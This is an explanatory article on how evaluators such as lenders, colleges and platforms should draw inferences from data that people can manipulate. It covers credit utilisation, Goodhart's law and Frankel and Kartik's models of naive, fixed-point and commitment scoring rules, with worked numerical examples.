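# Drawing inferences from data people can manipulate, when the decision-maker can commit to a rule

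## Judging people from data they can change

Inference from manipulable data is the problem of judging people or firms by records they can alter. Lenders use credit reports, colleges use test scores and search engines use the text of web pages. A borrower, student or website owner who knows this has a reason to make the record look better. Economists and computer scientists study how the decision-maker should respond, especially when the decision-maker can announce a rule in advance and keep to it.

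Credit scoring is one example. The American company Fair Isaac produces the FICO score, a number between 300 and 850 that lenders use to predict whether a borrower will repay. The score depends partly on credit utilisation, the share of a borrower's card limits that is in use. Fair Isaac's own analysis consistently finds more missed payments among borrowers with higher utilisation, according to *How do revolving accounts impact my FICO Score?* on its consumer website, myFICO. The score uses both the overall rate and the highest rates on single cards, as myFICO's *Understanding Accounts That May Affect Your Credit Utilization Ratio* explains, and the category that includes utilisation accounts for about 30% of a typical score.

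myFICO's *What Should My Credit Utilization Ratio Be?* gives the example of a borrower with three cards. Card A has a balance of $1,000 and a limit of $5,000, Card B has $4,000 against $10,000, and Card C has $750 against $1,000. Their utilization rates are 20%, 40% and 75%, and the overall rate is about 36%. Suppose the borrower had put $650 of that spending on Card A instead of Card C. Card C would be at 10% and Card A at 33%, so the highest rate on any card would be 40% instead of 75%. The debt would still be $5,750, and the borrower would be no more likely to repay it. Paying early can also lower the overall rate, because card companies typically report the balance on the day the statement closes.

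*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) opens with a consumer who spreads spending over several cards in this way. The lender is the evaluator, the party that observes data and decides. The borrower is the agent, who wants a more favourable decision. Utilisation is a feature, an observed measure of the agent. The borrower manipulates it by changing its value without changing the default risk that the lender wants to predict.

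People disagree about how common this is. Bloomberg (2017) reported that Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, had suggested that scores were losing their meaning because consumers were working so hard to raise them. A vice president at FICO replied that the company saw "no evidence of score gaming" and attributed rising card delinquencies to banks lending to more low-scoring customers. Neither gave figures that would settle the question. The article also describes Stan Kelman, a data scientist who had studied millions of anonymous credit reports at work. To raise his score, he used less than 5% of his total limit, sometimes paid his cards more than once a month and asked issuers for higher limits. He had deliberately defaulted on four cards in 2010, but by July 2017 his score was 842. Some of that rise would have happened without these tactics, because the old defaults dropped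 off his report after seven years.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Two warnings from the 1970s underlie most of this work. The first is Goodhart's law, from Goodhart (1975), *Problems of monetary management*: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." It is now often stated more loosely, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy after 1971, when the authorities adopted a new approach. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the paper, calls the operation of that approach "troublesome and at times unhappy". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the regularity may be real rather than a fluke and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

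In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason to expect such collapses. Econometric models describe people making the best decisions they can in their circumstances. Policy is part of those circumstances, so changing it changes people's decisions, and so the relationships in the model. In one of Lucas's examples, an investment tax credit has about seven times as much effect when firms expect it to come and go as when they expect it to last. A model that forecasts well while policy stays the same can therefore be useless for choosing a new policy.

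Lucas also described a solution, which is to estimate how behaviour varies with the rule. Lucas thought this was feasible only when the people affected know and understand the rule, because nobody can forecast responses to a string of unannounced decisions. The lender would therefore estimate what utilisation would predict under each scoring rule it might adopt, instead of relying on what utilisation predicted last year.

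### How the agent responds

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, answer that question in a model small enough to state in full. To keep "higher" meaning "better", let the feature be the share of credit that a borrower leaves unused. Each agent has two private characteristics. The natural action, η, is the value the feature would take if the decision did not depend on it. Gaming ability, γ, is how far the agent moves the feature for a given incentive. The evaluator sees only the feature itself, x, and makes a decision y by a linear rule:

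y = βx + β₀

The weight β is how much the decision changes when the feature rises by one unit. The constant β₀ shifts everyone's decision by the same amount.

The agent likes a high y but pays a cost for moving x away from η. Frankel and Kartik let the cost grow with the square of the distance, so that the agent maximises

y − (x − η)² / (2mγ)

where m is the general ease of manipulating this feature, common to all agents. Putting in the rule for y and setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the response:

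β − (x − η)/(mγ) = 0

x = η + mβγ

When the cost of manipulation is quadratic, its marginal cost starts at zero, so every agent with some gaming ability manipulates a little as soon as the weight β rises above zero, and the amount grows in proportion to β.

Utilisation has a high m because most versions of the FICO score use only the latest reported balances. An improvement therefore counts at once, whereas a late payment continues to affect the score. Gaming ability, γ, can reflect motivation as well as skill. Frankel and Kartik derive the same response for agents who face the same costs but differ in how much they want the better decision, so a borrower about to apply for a mortgage may have the same γ as a hobbyist who is skilled at raising their score.

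Suppose m = 1 and there are two borrowers. The first would naturally leave 60% of the available credit unused and has a gaming ability of 10. The second would naturally leave 50% unused and has a gaming ability of 30. If the lender ignores this feature, they show 60% and 50%. If the lender gives it a weight of 1, they show 70% and 80%, so the second borrower looks better despite having the worse natural record.

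The evaluator wants the decision y to match the natural action η, and its loss is the squared error, (y − η)². It gives no weight to the burden of manipulation on the agents, and manipulation has no effect on η. These are simplifications, and so is using η as the target. Ball instead treats the quality the evaluator cares about as a separate quantity, correlated with the natural level of each feature.

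The assumption that fits credit least well is that all borrowers with the same γ manipulate by the same amount, however good their records. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy, 2024) instead derives the incentive to manipulate from loan pricing. A given improvement in the assessed chance of repayment cuts the interest rate by less when that chance is already high, so in its standard models borrowers with better true records manipulate less. A credit expert interviewed by Bloomberg similarly said that a score of 850 brings no benefit beyond those of a 760 or 780. The restriction to linear rules also matters. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) points out that nonlinear menus can exploit facts about how gaming ability is distributed even where linear scoring has become ineffective. The linear model's advantage is that it gives a single number,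 β, for comparing rules.

### Naive, fixed-point and commitment rules

An evaluator fits the naive rule to unmanipulated data, as if behaviour would not change. Before the lender uses the feature, x equals η for everyone, so a regression of η on x has a slope of 1 and a constant of 0, and the naive rule is y = x. Once the lender adopts this rule, borrowers show η + mγ, and each decision is too high by mγ. The errors for the two borrowers above are 10 and 30, so the average squared error is 500. Ignoring the feature and giving both borrowers 55 would have produced an average squared error of 25.

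Gamba and Hennesy give a more exact form of Goodhart's law for this situation. Their lender estimates a scoring model on earlier borrowers who faced no such model, publishes the coefficients, and later re-estimates them on borrowers who have responded. The new intercept, slope or both are lower, unless the feature's coefficient was zero to begin with, because then borrowers have no reason to manipulate it.

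An evaluator who notices the change can refit the rule, see behaviour change again, and refit once more. If this process settles, it settles on a fixed-point rule, one that is the best response to the data it itself induces. Write β̂(β) for the slope that a regression of η on x would have if agents were responding to the weight β. A fixed-point weight then satisfies

β = β̂(β)

with the constant chosen to match. Frankel and Kartik read this rule in two ways. It may be where a powerful evaluator, such as a dominant search engine, ends up after repeated adjustment. It may also describe a competitive market: with many banks, any one bank that used credit data less than fully would only put itself at a disadvantage to the others, so each of them makes the best use of the data as they stand.

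The commitment rule is the best rule once the evaluator takes the agents' response into account. It minimises the expected value, E, of the squared error after the response has been substituted for x:

E[(β(η + mβγ) + β₀ − η)²]

The weight appears twice in this expression. The outer β is how the evaluator uses the feature, and the inner β is the incentive that the same rule gives agents. A naive evaluator leaves out the inner term. An evaluator at the fixed point has the right data but treats the inner β as a given fact about how people behave. An evaluator who can commit to a rule chooses both at once.

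Game theorists distinguish the two rules by the order of moves. The fixed-point rule is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which both sides move at the same time, each doing the best it can against what the other is doing. The commitment rule is the solution to the Stackelberg game, in which a leader, here the evaluator, moves first and a follower responds.

An evaluator moves first only if the agents know its rule and it cannot revise that rule after seeing the data. Ball explains why the second condition matters. Suppose an evaluator tries to discourage manipulation by announcing a rule that is less sensitive to the features. Agents manipulate less, so the features become more informative, and the evaluator now wants to make its decision more sensitive to them. Agents who foresee this will not believe the announcement.

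The first condition does not always hold either. Researchers usually assume that agents see the rule before they act, but *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) observes that real decision-makers may withhold it to prevent manipulation, and that agents will still try to improve their outcomes. In credit scoring, the rule is partly disclosed. Gamba and Hennesy quote Fair Isaac as writing that, where regulators scrutinise scoring models, the effect of each variable must be traceable and clearly explained. Borrowers can read the company's general advice, and Kelman learned more by looking for correlations in other people's reports.

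### Two sources of error

The value of commitment shows up when the evaluator's expected error is split in two. Let η̂(x) be the best linear estimate of η from x, given how agents respond to the rule in force. Then

E[(y − η)²] = E[(η̂(x) − η)²] + E[(y − η̂(x))²]

The first term on the right is the information loss, the error that remains when the evaluator makes the best use of the manipulated data. The second is the misallocation loss, the further error from not making the best use of the data once people have manipulated it. There is no cross term because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with x, and both y and η̂(x) are linear in x.

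If a rule ignores the feature x, nobody manipulates it, so x reveals η exactly and there is no information loss. The evaluator doesn't use this information, so the whole error is misallocation loss. At the fixed point, misallocation loss is zero by definition, and any remaining error is information loss. Refitting the rule cannot remove this error because it would produce the same rule.

An evaluator might accept some misallocation because the weight also affects the quality of the data. Suppose the lender in the example sets a weight of 0.5. Both borrowers then show 65, so the lender can't use that number to tell them apart. The best the lender can do is give each of them 55, for an average squared error of 25, all of it information loss. At a weight of 0.25, they show 62.5 and 57.5. With the constant set to be right on average, the decisions are about 55.6 and 54.4. These are much too close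 together, since the borrowers' natural actions are 60 and 50, and a lender free to revise the rule would move them further apart. Yet the average squared error falls to about 19, all of it misallocation.

With only two borrowers, any gap between their figures is enough to tell them apart. In a large population, a single feature can mix natural action with gaming ability, which makes the data less informative by degrees. Frankel and Kartik call this muddling, and in their model the evaluator still gains from setting the weight below its fixed-point value. Gamba and Hennesy find that a higher weight can be better when manipulation comes in one fixed size. A lender may then do better with a steeper rule because it leads every borrower to manipulate by the same amount, which the lender can subtract.

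## When manipulation destroys information and when it does not

Manipulation doesn't always make data less informative. Suppose the two borrowers in the earlier example had the same gaming ability, 20. At a weight of 1, with m = 1, each would raise the share of credit left unused by 20 points, from 60% and 50% to 80% and 70%. A lender who knew this could subtract 20 points from both figures and recover the natural actions exactly.

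### Distortion that the observer can subtract

Economists call it signal-jamming when an agent interferes with data that somebody else is trying to learn from, but has no private knowledge of the thing to be learned. The best-known case is Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns (1999). Nobody knows how talented a manager is, including the manager. Employers judge talent from output, which also depends on effort and luck, so the manager works harder to look talented. Employers can work out how much effort a manager in that position will make, and they subtract its effect from output. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, fixed some mathematical errors in the model and found that its results remained qualitatively the same.

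The manager's effort fools nobody, but the manager has to keep making it. Employers subtract the effort they expect when they judge talent, whether or not the manager makes it, so a manager who made less effort would seem less talented than they are. Borrowers who are equally able to game the data are in the same position.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, applied the idea to competition between firms. An entrant doesn't know how profitable it will be, and uses its current profit to decide whether to stay in the market. An established firm preys on the entrant to depress that profit. Because the entrant knows the established firm's characteristics, it can work out how much predation to expect and allow for it. Rasmusen (1997) changed one assumption, so that the established firm knows the size of the market and the potential entrant does not. Under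 some conditions, the established firm then makes a large market look just like a small one, so the potential entrant can't tell which it faces.

Subtraction is also harder when the decision is yes or no. In Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda (2015), *Equilibrium Persuasion*, a college admits everyone whose exam score reaches a cutoff, and the score is a noisy measure of what the candidate aimed for. All candidates face the same costs of manipulation, but those near the cutoff have the most to gain from a few extra points, so they manipulate most. Scores pile up just above the cutoff and thin out just below it. The college's estimates of ability are still right on average, but it admits more candidates than it would if nobody could manipulate, and it is worse off.

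Suppose a college tries to correct for coaching by setting a higher cutoff for coached students than for equally able students without coaching. In the model, a larger fraction of the coached students still gets in, and those admitted are weaker on average. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda point to Britain, where privately educated students were more likely to enter leading universities but 5% less likely to earn a first-class degree once there.

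### Separation at a cost

Agents can also distort their actions by very different amounts without hiding any information. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling, workers know their own productivity, but employers see only an action such as education. Spence's key assumption, single-crossing, is that each increase in the action is less of a burden for more productive workers, the higher types. Higher types can therefore take an action just high enough that lower types won't copy it. In the resulting separating equilibrium, each type takes a different action, so employers can infer a worker's type from the action.

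A textbook case shows how this works. Let θ be the worker's type. Being taken for type θ is worth θ to the worker, and an action of size a costs a/θ. Write A(θ) for the action that type θ takes in equilibrium. For nobody to gain from going slightly further, the marginal cost, 1/θ, must equal the marginal gain in reputation, 1/A′(θ). So A′(θ) = θ, and since the lowest type takes no action,

A(θ) = θ²/2

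A worker of type 2 takes an action of 2, which costs 1 and leaves a net gain of 1. To copy type 4, this worker would have to take an action of 8, which would cost 4, as much as the better reputation is worth, and leave a net gain of zero. The same action costs a type 4 worker only 2, leaving a net gain of 2.

Both workers spend half of what their reputation is worth to them. Frankel and Kartik (2026) generalised this figure in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*. If a 1% rise in perceived type raises the benefit by b%, and a 1% rise in true type lowers the cost of any given action by c%, the share of the benefit lost is b/(b + c). Raising the stakes or making the test harder doesn't change that share, provided the cost is the difficulty of the action times a factor that depends only on type.

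The observer loses no information at any level of stakes, so the equilibrium rule already matches every decision to the agent's type. As Frankel and Kartik note in their work on manipulable data, an evaluator who cares only about accuracy therefore gains nothing from commitment.

### Two traits in one number

Single-crossing fails when agents differ in both natural action and gaming ability. With the original numbers, the careful borrower has a natural action of 60% and a gaming ability of 10, and the skilled gamer has 50% and 30. With m = 1, the marginal cost of raising the feature is (x − η)/γ. At 62% it is 0.2 for the careful borrower and 0.4 for the gamer. At 65% it is 0.5 for both. At 70% it is 1 for the careful borrower and about 0.67 for the gamer. Which borrower has the lower marginal cost depends on the level of the feature, so there is no level that the gamer reliably can't reach.

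A high x may therefore come from a high η or a high γ. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, analysed this muddling. How bad it is depends on how much each trait varies in the population. Write ση for the standard deviation of natural actions and σγ for that of gaming ability, and suppose for now that the two are uncorrelated. Since x = η + mβγ,

Var(x) = ση² + m²β²σγ²

Cov(x, η) = ση²

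The share of the variance of η that x accounts for is the squared correlation between them, Cov(x, η)²/(Var(x)·ση²). Dividing top and bottom by ση⁴ gives

R²(x, η) = 1/(1 + k²β²), where k = mσγ/ση

The same steps for gaming ability, starting from Cov(x, γ) = mβσγ², give

R²(x, γ) = k²β²/(1 + k²β²)

The two shares add up to 1, so whatever the evaluator stops learning about natural actions it learns about gaming ability instead.

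The number k measures how open the feature is to manipulation, by comparing the spread of manipulation at a weight of 1 with the spread of natural actions. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so k = 1. At a weight of 0, x accounts for all of the variance of η and none of the variance of γ. At a weight of 0.5, it accounts for 80% of the variance of η and 20% of the variance of γ. At a weight of 1, it accounts for half of each. Since the variance of η is 100, the information loss rises from 0 to 20 and then to 50.

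Average gaming ability doesn't appear in the formula. If every borrower became 20 points better at manipulation, the lender could change the constant in its rule and lose nothing. Only differences in gaming ability between borrowers cause harm. Equal gaming abilities did no damage in the opening example because σγ was 0, which made k 0.

Several earlier papers supplied parts of this model. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, studied firms that rely on supervisors to judge workers. Supervisors have favourites, so a worker's good report may reflect how well they performed or how much the supervisor likes them. Frankel and Kartik credit this paper with the first version of the framework, including the idea that stronger incentives can leave a firm with worse information about its workers. In the 1993 working paper, Prendergast and Topel had already concluded that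 firms would respond by making pay less sensitive to performance, "even when workers are risk neutral".

Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) studied managers who can bias their financial reports. Investors don't know exactly what each manager stands to gain, so they can't subtract the bias. Bénabou and Tirole (2006) studied generosity. People differ in how much they care about others, money and reputation, so observers can't be sure why somebody did a good deed. Both papers used linear responses and quadratic costs, which is why x has a simple form.

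### Higher stakes and more observers

The formula above takes the weight as given. In *Muddled Information* no evaluator announces a rule. Agents care about what observers will believe, and observers interpret x correctly given how agents behave. In the leading example the agent maximises

s·η̂(x) − (x − η)²/γ

where η̂(x) is the observers' estimate of the natural action and s is the stakes, the value to the agent of raising that estimate by one unit. Observers who know that the stakes have risen discount high values of x more heavily, and this discourages some of the extra manipulation. It doesn't discourage all of it. Frankel and Kartik show that higher stakes, or a feature that is easier to manipulate, reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

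The result also holds for other benefit and cost functions, provided that gaming ability varies and neither trait alone determines who finds high actions easier. If natural action alone determined this, single-crossing would hold and the observer could separate the types. Frankel and Kartik use "less information" to mean that the best linear estimate of η becomes less accurate. This implies that the data have become less useful for every possible decision, but only when the two traits are jointly normal.

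One consequence is an externality, a cost that one party's choice imposes on others. Frankel and Kartik found that showing agents' actions to additional observers can worsen the information of those who already had access. Suppose one lender uses the feature, k is 1 and the traits are uncorrelated. At the fixed point the weight is about 0.68, and x accounts for about 68% of the variance of η. Now a second lender of equal importance to borrowers gets the same data. Borrowers respond to the sum of the two weights, so each lender's fixed-point weight solves

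β = 1/(1 + (2β)²)

The solution is a weight of 0.5 for each lender. Each relies on the data less than the first lender did alone, but the combined weight has risen to 1, and x now accounts for only 50% of the variance. The first lender's information has become worse although its own business has not changed.

Sharing the data may still be worthwhile. In this example, the second lender starts with no information about individual borrowers and gets half of what there is to know, which is more than the first lender loses. Sharing would be less worthwhile if the new observer had little use for the information but borrowers cared a great deal about its decisions. This could happen with landlords or employers who use credit records only to break ties, if applicants believed that the records decided the outcome.

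### When the two traits are correlated

Natural action and gaming ability are often correlated. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation in college admissions, because better-off families tend to provide both stronger schooling and more help with test preparation. They think a negative correlation is plausible in online shopping, because an unscrupulous seller may both buy fake reviews and sell lower-quality products.

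With a correlation of ρ, the share of the variance of η that x accounts for becomes

R²(x, η) = (1 + ρkβ)²/(1 + 2ρkβ + k²β²)

For k = 1, this gives:

| Weight β | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 80% | 89% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |

A positive correlation reduces the loss of information because a student who is good at preparing for tests is also likely to be well prepared for college. Raising the weight still makes the data worse, but the share doesn't fall all the way to zero. At very high weights x measures little except gaming ability, and the share approaches ρ², or 25% in this example, which is what it would be if the college observed only gaming ability.

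With a negative correlation, the good sellers' advantage in quality and the bad sellers' fake reviews offset each other. At ρ = −0.5 and a weight of 2 they cancel, and a linear estimate based on the rating is worthless. At higher weights a better rating indicates a worse product, and a platform that understood this could learn something from the ratings again. More weight therefore doesn't always mean less information when the correlation is negative. A negative correlation also allows several fixed points with a positive weight, whereas a zero or positive correlation guarantees exactly one.

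### When gaming ability is worth knowing

These calculations assume that the evaluator wants to know η. A college may also care about γ, because a student who can prepare well for an exam may be able to prepare well for a course. Suppose m = 1 and the college wants to know the average of the two traits, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. At a weight of 0, the score is η alone and accounts for half of the variance of that average. At a weight of 1, manipulation adds γ to the score, making it η + γ, which is twice the average, so the college learns the average exactly.

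Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, found evidence of this kind in Brazil. Between 2009 and 2017, the country's federal universities replaced their own entrance tests with a national exam, the ENEM, at different times in different states. Many final-year students would have taken the ENEM anyway, because the government also used it to measure school quality. Since most Brazilians attend college close to home, the exam mattered far more to students in states whose universities had adopted it. The study compared changes in results between states where the stakes rose and states where they did not.

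The gap in average scores between private and public school students widened by about 10%, mostly because private school students did better. Students at schools with a curriculum built around test preparation made especially large gains. Yet the correlation between scores and later college success, measured by whether students stayed enrolled and graduated, rose by roughly 10–30%. It rose even among students in the same college programmes, so the increase was not simply due to high scorers getting into different programmes.

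This doesn't contradict the muddling model, which predicts a loss of information about natural actions and leaves open what else an observer might value. But it undermines the common assumption that test preparation only adds noise. Reyes and colleagues suggest that gaming ability can reflect a capacity to learn, or traits such as work ethic. Alternatively, preparation may have taught students something useful, in which case it was not pure manipulation. Private school students improved across a wide range of skills and tended to improve most in those that better predicted college outcomes, which fits either explanation. The evidence on earnings was inconclusive because the wage data came too early in the students' careers.

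## Committing to give one manipulable measure less weight

When an evaluator wants to know only the natural action, raising the weight on a muddled feature makes decisions follow the feature more closely but also makes the feature less informative about that action. An evaluator who can commit to a rule can balance these two effects. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best linear rule gives the feature some weight, but less than any fixed-point rule with a positive weight. They call this flattening, because the line relating decisions to the feature becomes less steep.

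### A worked example

Let m and both standard deviations equal 1, and suppose that natural action and gaming ability are uncorrelated. Each agent then shows x = η + βγ. Write μη and μγ for the average natural action and the average gaming ability. Once the evaluator has set the constant so that decisions are right on average, the error for each agent is

y − η = β²(γ − μγ) − (1 − β)(η − μη)

The part with η arises because the decision rises by only β when the natural action rises by 1. The part with γ is the reward for gaming. The weight enters it twice, because the agent manipulates in proportion to β and the evaluator then multiplies the result by β. Squaring the error and averaging over agents gives the loss:

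L(β) = (1 − β)² + β⁴

A regression of η on x has a slope of 1/(1 + β²) here, so the fixed-point weight solves

β³ + β − 1 = 0

which gives β ≈ 0.68. The commitment weight minimises L. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by 2 gives

2β³ + β − 1 = 0

and β ≈ 0.59. The only difference between the two equations is the 2 in front of β³. An evaluator at the fixed point takes the amount of manipulation as given, and so counts only half of the harm that a higher weight does through gaming.

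Each loss consists of information loss, which is β²/(1 + β²), and misallocation loss, which is the rest. The variance of η is 1, so the figures are also shares of that variance.

| Rule | Weight | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Commitment rule | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| Fixed-point rule | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
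| Naive rule | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The naive rule does no better than ignoring the feature, even though the table assumes that the evaluator has corrected the constant. A fully naive evaluator leaves the constant at 0, which adds the square of the average manipulation to the loss.

Most of the improvement comes from taking account of manipulation, even without commitment. If natural actions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, as in the earlier lending example, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 10 points when the lender ignores the feature, about 5.6 at the fixed point, and about 5.4 with commitment. Compared with the fixed point, commitment lowers the average squared error by about 9%, a modest gain.

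The commitment rule also leaves information unused. When agents respond to a weight of 0.59, a regression of η on x has a slope of about 0.74. If two borrowers' figures differ by 10 points, the lender's best estimate is that their natural actions differ by 7.4 points, but its rule treats them as 5.9 points apart. The slope is also higher than the fixed-point weight, because x is more informative about η when the lender gives it less weight. A lender who looked at the new data would therefore be tempted to abandon the rule.

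Statisticians often shrink regression coefficients because a model fitted to a limited sample picks up chance patterns. Frankel and Kartik's argument doesn't depend on sample size, so a lender with unlimited data would still want the lower weight.

The lender must, however, be able to influence how people behave. Frankel and Kartik suggest that Google should respond less to page elements that website owners can easily manipulate than it would if it took their manipulation as given. A single college has less influence because students prepare for an exam that many colleges use. Each college will therefore tend to use the scores as fully as the data justify, and Frankel and Kartik infer that admissions may become less accurate as competition between colleges increases. Giving the scores less weight would then require government intervention or an agreement among the colleges.

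### Why a small cut in the weight helps

At the fixed point, misallocation loss is zero, its minimum. A smooth curve is almost flat near its minimum, so a small change in the weight adds hardly any misallocation loss. Information loss, however, falls steadily as the weight falls.

Suppose the evaluator lowers the weight by 0.01, from 0.682 to 0.672. Information loss falls by about 0.0064 and misallocation loss rises by about 0.0004. If the cut is 0.02 instead, information loss falls by 0.0128 and misallocation loss rises by 0.0015. Doubling the cut roughly doubles the fall in information loss and quadruples the rise in misallocation loss. A small enough cut therefore always reduces the total loss, but eventually a further cut adds as much misallocation loss as it removes in information loss.

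The same reasoning shows that the evaluator should give the feature some weight, however easy it is to manipulate. Information loss is at its minimum of zero when the evaluator ignores the feature, so a small positive weight adds very little information loss and reduces misallocation by more.

These results hold even when the two traits are correlated. The correlation between x and η is 1 when the weight is zero, and Frankel and Kartik show that it falls steadily as the weight rises. It is still positive at any fixed point with a positive weight, so a slightly lower weight gives better information.

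### Why the local argument is not enough

A small cut can improve on the fixed point without leading to the best rule overall. In the uncorrelated case this is not a concern, because the loss curve is a simple bowl with one lowest point. Once the traits are correlated, the loss as a share of the variance of η becomes

L(β) = (1 − β)² + k²β⁴ − 2ρkβ²(1 − β)

where k = mσγ/ση, the measure of how open the feature is to manipulation, and ρ is the correlation. This curve can have more than one low point, and there can be several fixed points.

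When k = 4 and the correlation is 0.9, well-prepared students also tend to be much better than others at gaming the exam. If the college gave high scores a negative weight, students would try to score badly, and the best gamers would lower their scores the most. Since they also tend to be the best prepared, a low score would then be a sign of a strong student, and a negative weight could be the college's best response to those scores. There are two negative fixed points, at weights of about −0.30 and −0.54.

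The college would not get out of this situation by making small changes that each improve accuracy. From either of these fixed points, a small change improves accuracy only if it makes the weight more negative. The loss reaches a local minimum of about 0.48 at a weight of −0.58, but a weight of 0.38 would reduce it to 0.07.

Frankel and Kartik therefore need a proof that covers the whole loss curve. They first show that every negative weight does worse than some weight of zero or more. They then show that the best weight must lie between 0 and 2, and that the loss changes from falling to rising only once in that range. Since the loss is rising at every positive fixed point, the best weight must be smaller than all of them.

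Negative correlations can produce several positive fixed points too. Frankel and Kartik plot a case with k = 0.24 and a correlation of −0.99, with three fixed points, at weights of about 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8. The rule at each of these weights is the best response to its own data, but the loss is less than 1% of the variance of η at the lowest weight and 62% at the highest.

### How much to flatten

The commitment and fixed-point weights depend only on k and ρ. The following table gives some examples, with losses as shares of the variance of η.

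| k | ρ | Fixed-point weight | Commitment weight | Loss at fixed point | Loss with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.152 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.318 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.500 | 0.461 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.800 | 0.771 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.529 | 0.430 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.151 | 0.145 |

With no correlation, both weights fall from 1 towards 0 as k rises, but the commitment weight is never more than about 21% below the fixed-point weight. For general k, the equations in the worked example become k²β³ + β − 1 = 0 at the fixed point and 2k²β³ + β − 1 = 0 under commitment. When k is very large, both weights are close to zero, so k²β³ must be close to 1 at the fixed point and close to ½ under commitment. The ratio of the commitment weight to the fixed-point weight therefore falls towards the cube root of ½, or about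 0.79, as k rises.

With no correlation, commitment reduces the loss by at most 9%, as in the worked example, and this maximum occurs when k is near 1. The reduction is smaller elsewhere because there is little manipulation to discourage when k is small, and the feature is of little use under either rule when k is very large.

Frankel and Kartik find that a higher correlation between natural actions and gaming ability raises the commitment weight when k is above ¾ and lowers it when k is below ¾. At exactly ¾, the weight is ⅔ whatever the correlation. This follows from the last term of the loss formula. A flat rule gives too little to people with high natural actions, and gaming gives too much to people with high gaming ability. When these are the same people, the errors partly cancel. The size of this effect is proportional to β²(1 − β), which is greatest at β = ⅔, so a higher correlation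 moves the best weight towards ⅔ from either side.

The value of commitment depends more on the sign of the correlation than on k. With k = 1, commitment cuts the loss by 19% when the correlation is −0.5, but by less than 4% when it is 0.5. If the correlation is negative on sales platforms and positive in college admissions, as Frankel and Kartik suggest, a platform has more to gain from committing to a flatter rule than a college does.

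In an extreme case, commitment lets the platform get nearly every decision right. Suppose the correlation is almost −1, so that the worse a seller's product is, the more the seller inflates its rating. If k is exactly ¼ and the platform sets a weight of 2, fake reviews shrink the differences between sellers' ratings to about half their true size, and the weight doubles them back.

Now let k be slightly more than ¼. At a weight of 2, the differences shrink to a little less than half, so the best response is a weight slightly above 2. The higher weight encourages more fake reviews, which shrink the differences further. With k = 0.255 and a correlation of −0.999, the smallest weight that is a best response to itself is about 3.9. At that weight, ratings reveal almost nothing about quality, and the loss is 97% of the variance of η. A platform could reduce the loss to 0.2% by committing to a weight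 of about 1.8. Frankel and Kartik prove that the gap between the losses with and without commitment can be arbitrarily close to the full variance, but only as the correlation approaches −1, and real sellers are unlikely to be so predictable.

### When a higher weight is better

Flattening means giving the measure less weight than the fixed-point rule does, but that weight can still be higher than the naive rule's weight of 1. If the correlation ρ is zero or positive, the commitment weight is always below 1. If ρ is negative, the commitment weight is above 1 whenever 2k is less than −ρ.

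Suppose a platform has k = 0.2 and a correlation of −0.5. Sellers of worse products fake more reviews, so ratings understate the true differences in quality, and the platform has to give them a weight above 1 to correct for this. The fixed-point weight is about 1.07 and the commitment weight about 1.02. A platform that followed only the general advice to give manipulable data less weight, and cut its weight to 0.9, would end up further from the best rule than if it had stayed at 1.07.

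The result can also reverse when the evaluator values gaming ability itself. Let the evaluator's target be

(1 − κ)η + κγ

where κ is the importance of gaming ability relative to natural action. For uncorrelated traits, Frankel and Kartik find that the evaluator should flatten the fixed-point rule if κ is below

κ̄ = 1 − (√(1 + 4m) − 1)/(2m)

and make it steeper if κ is above this threshold. At m = 1 the threshold is about 0.38.

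Apart from the constant, the decision under the fixed-point rule is βη + mβ²γ. If β = 1 − κ and mβ² = κ, this is exactly the evaluator's target, and the rule makes no errors. Both conditions hold only when m(1 − κ)² = κ, which has the solution κ̄. If the evaluator puts less weight than κ̄ on gaming ability, the fixed-point rule rewards it too much, and if the evaluator puts more weight on it, the rule rewards it too little. The threshold doesn't depend on how much either trait varies, but it rises with m, reaching one half at m = 2. When a feature is very easy to manipulate, even a college that values test-taking skill may already be rewarding it too much.

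A college that cares equally about the two traits has κ = 0.5. With m = 1 and equal variances, its fixed-point weight is about 0.59 and its commitment weight about 0.63. Reyes and colleagues found that scores in Brazil predicted college success better after the stakes rose, which suggests that some admissions systems may be in this position.

An evaluator who wants people to make more effort has a reason to raise the measure's weight, while one who also considers how manipulation burdens them has a reason to lower it further.

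### Beyond linear rules

All of these results compare linear rules with one another. In their slides, Frankel and Kartik answer "Typically yes" to whether nonlinear rules can do better. They defend linear rules as simple, close to the regressions that evaluators already run, and easier for outsiders to verify. Each linear rule also has a single slope, which makes it clear what it means for one to be flatter than another.

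If the two traits follow a joint normal distribution, or another elliptical distribution, the linear fixed-point rule remains an equilibrium even when the evaluator and the agents can use any strategy. The commitment rule is the best linear rule, but the best rule overall could be nonlinear, with steep and flat sections.

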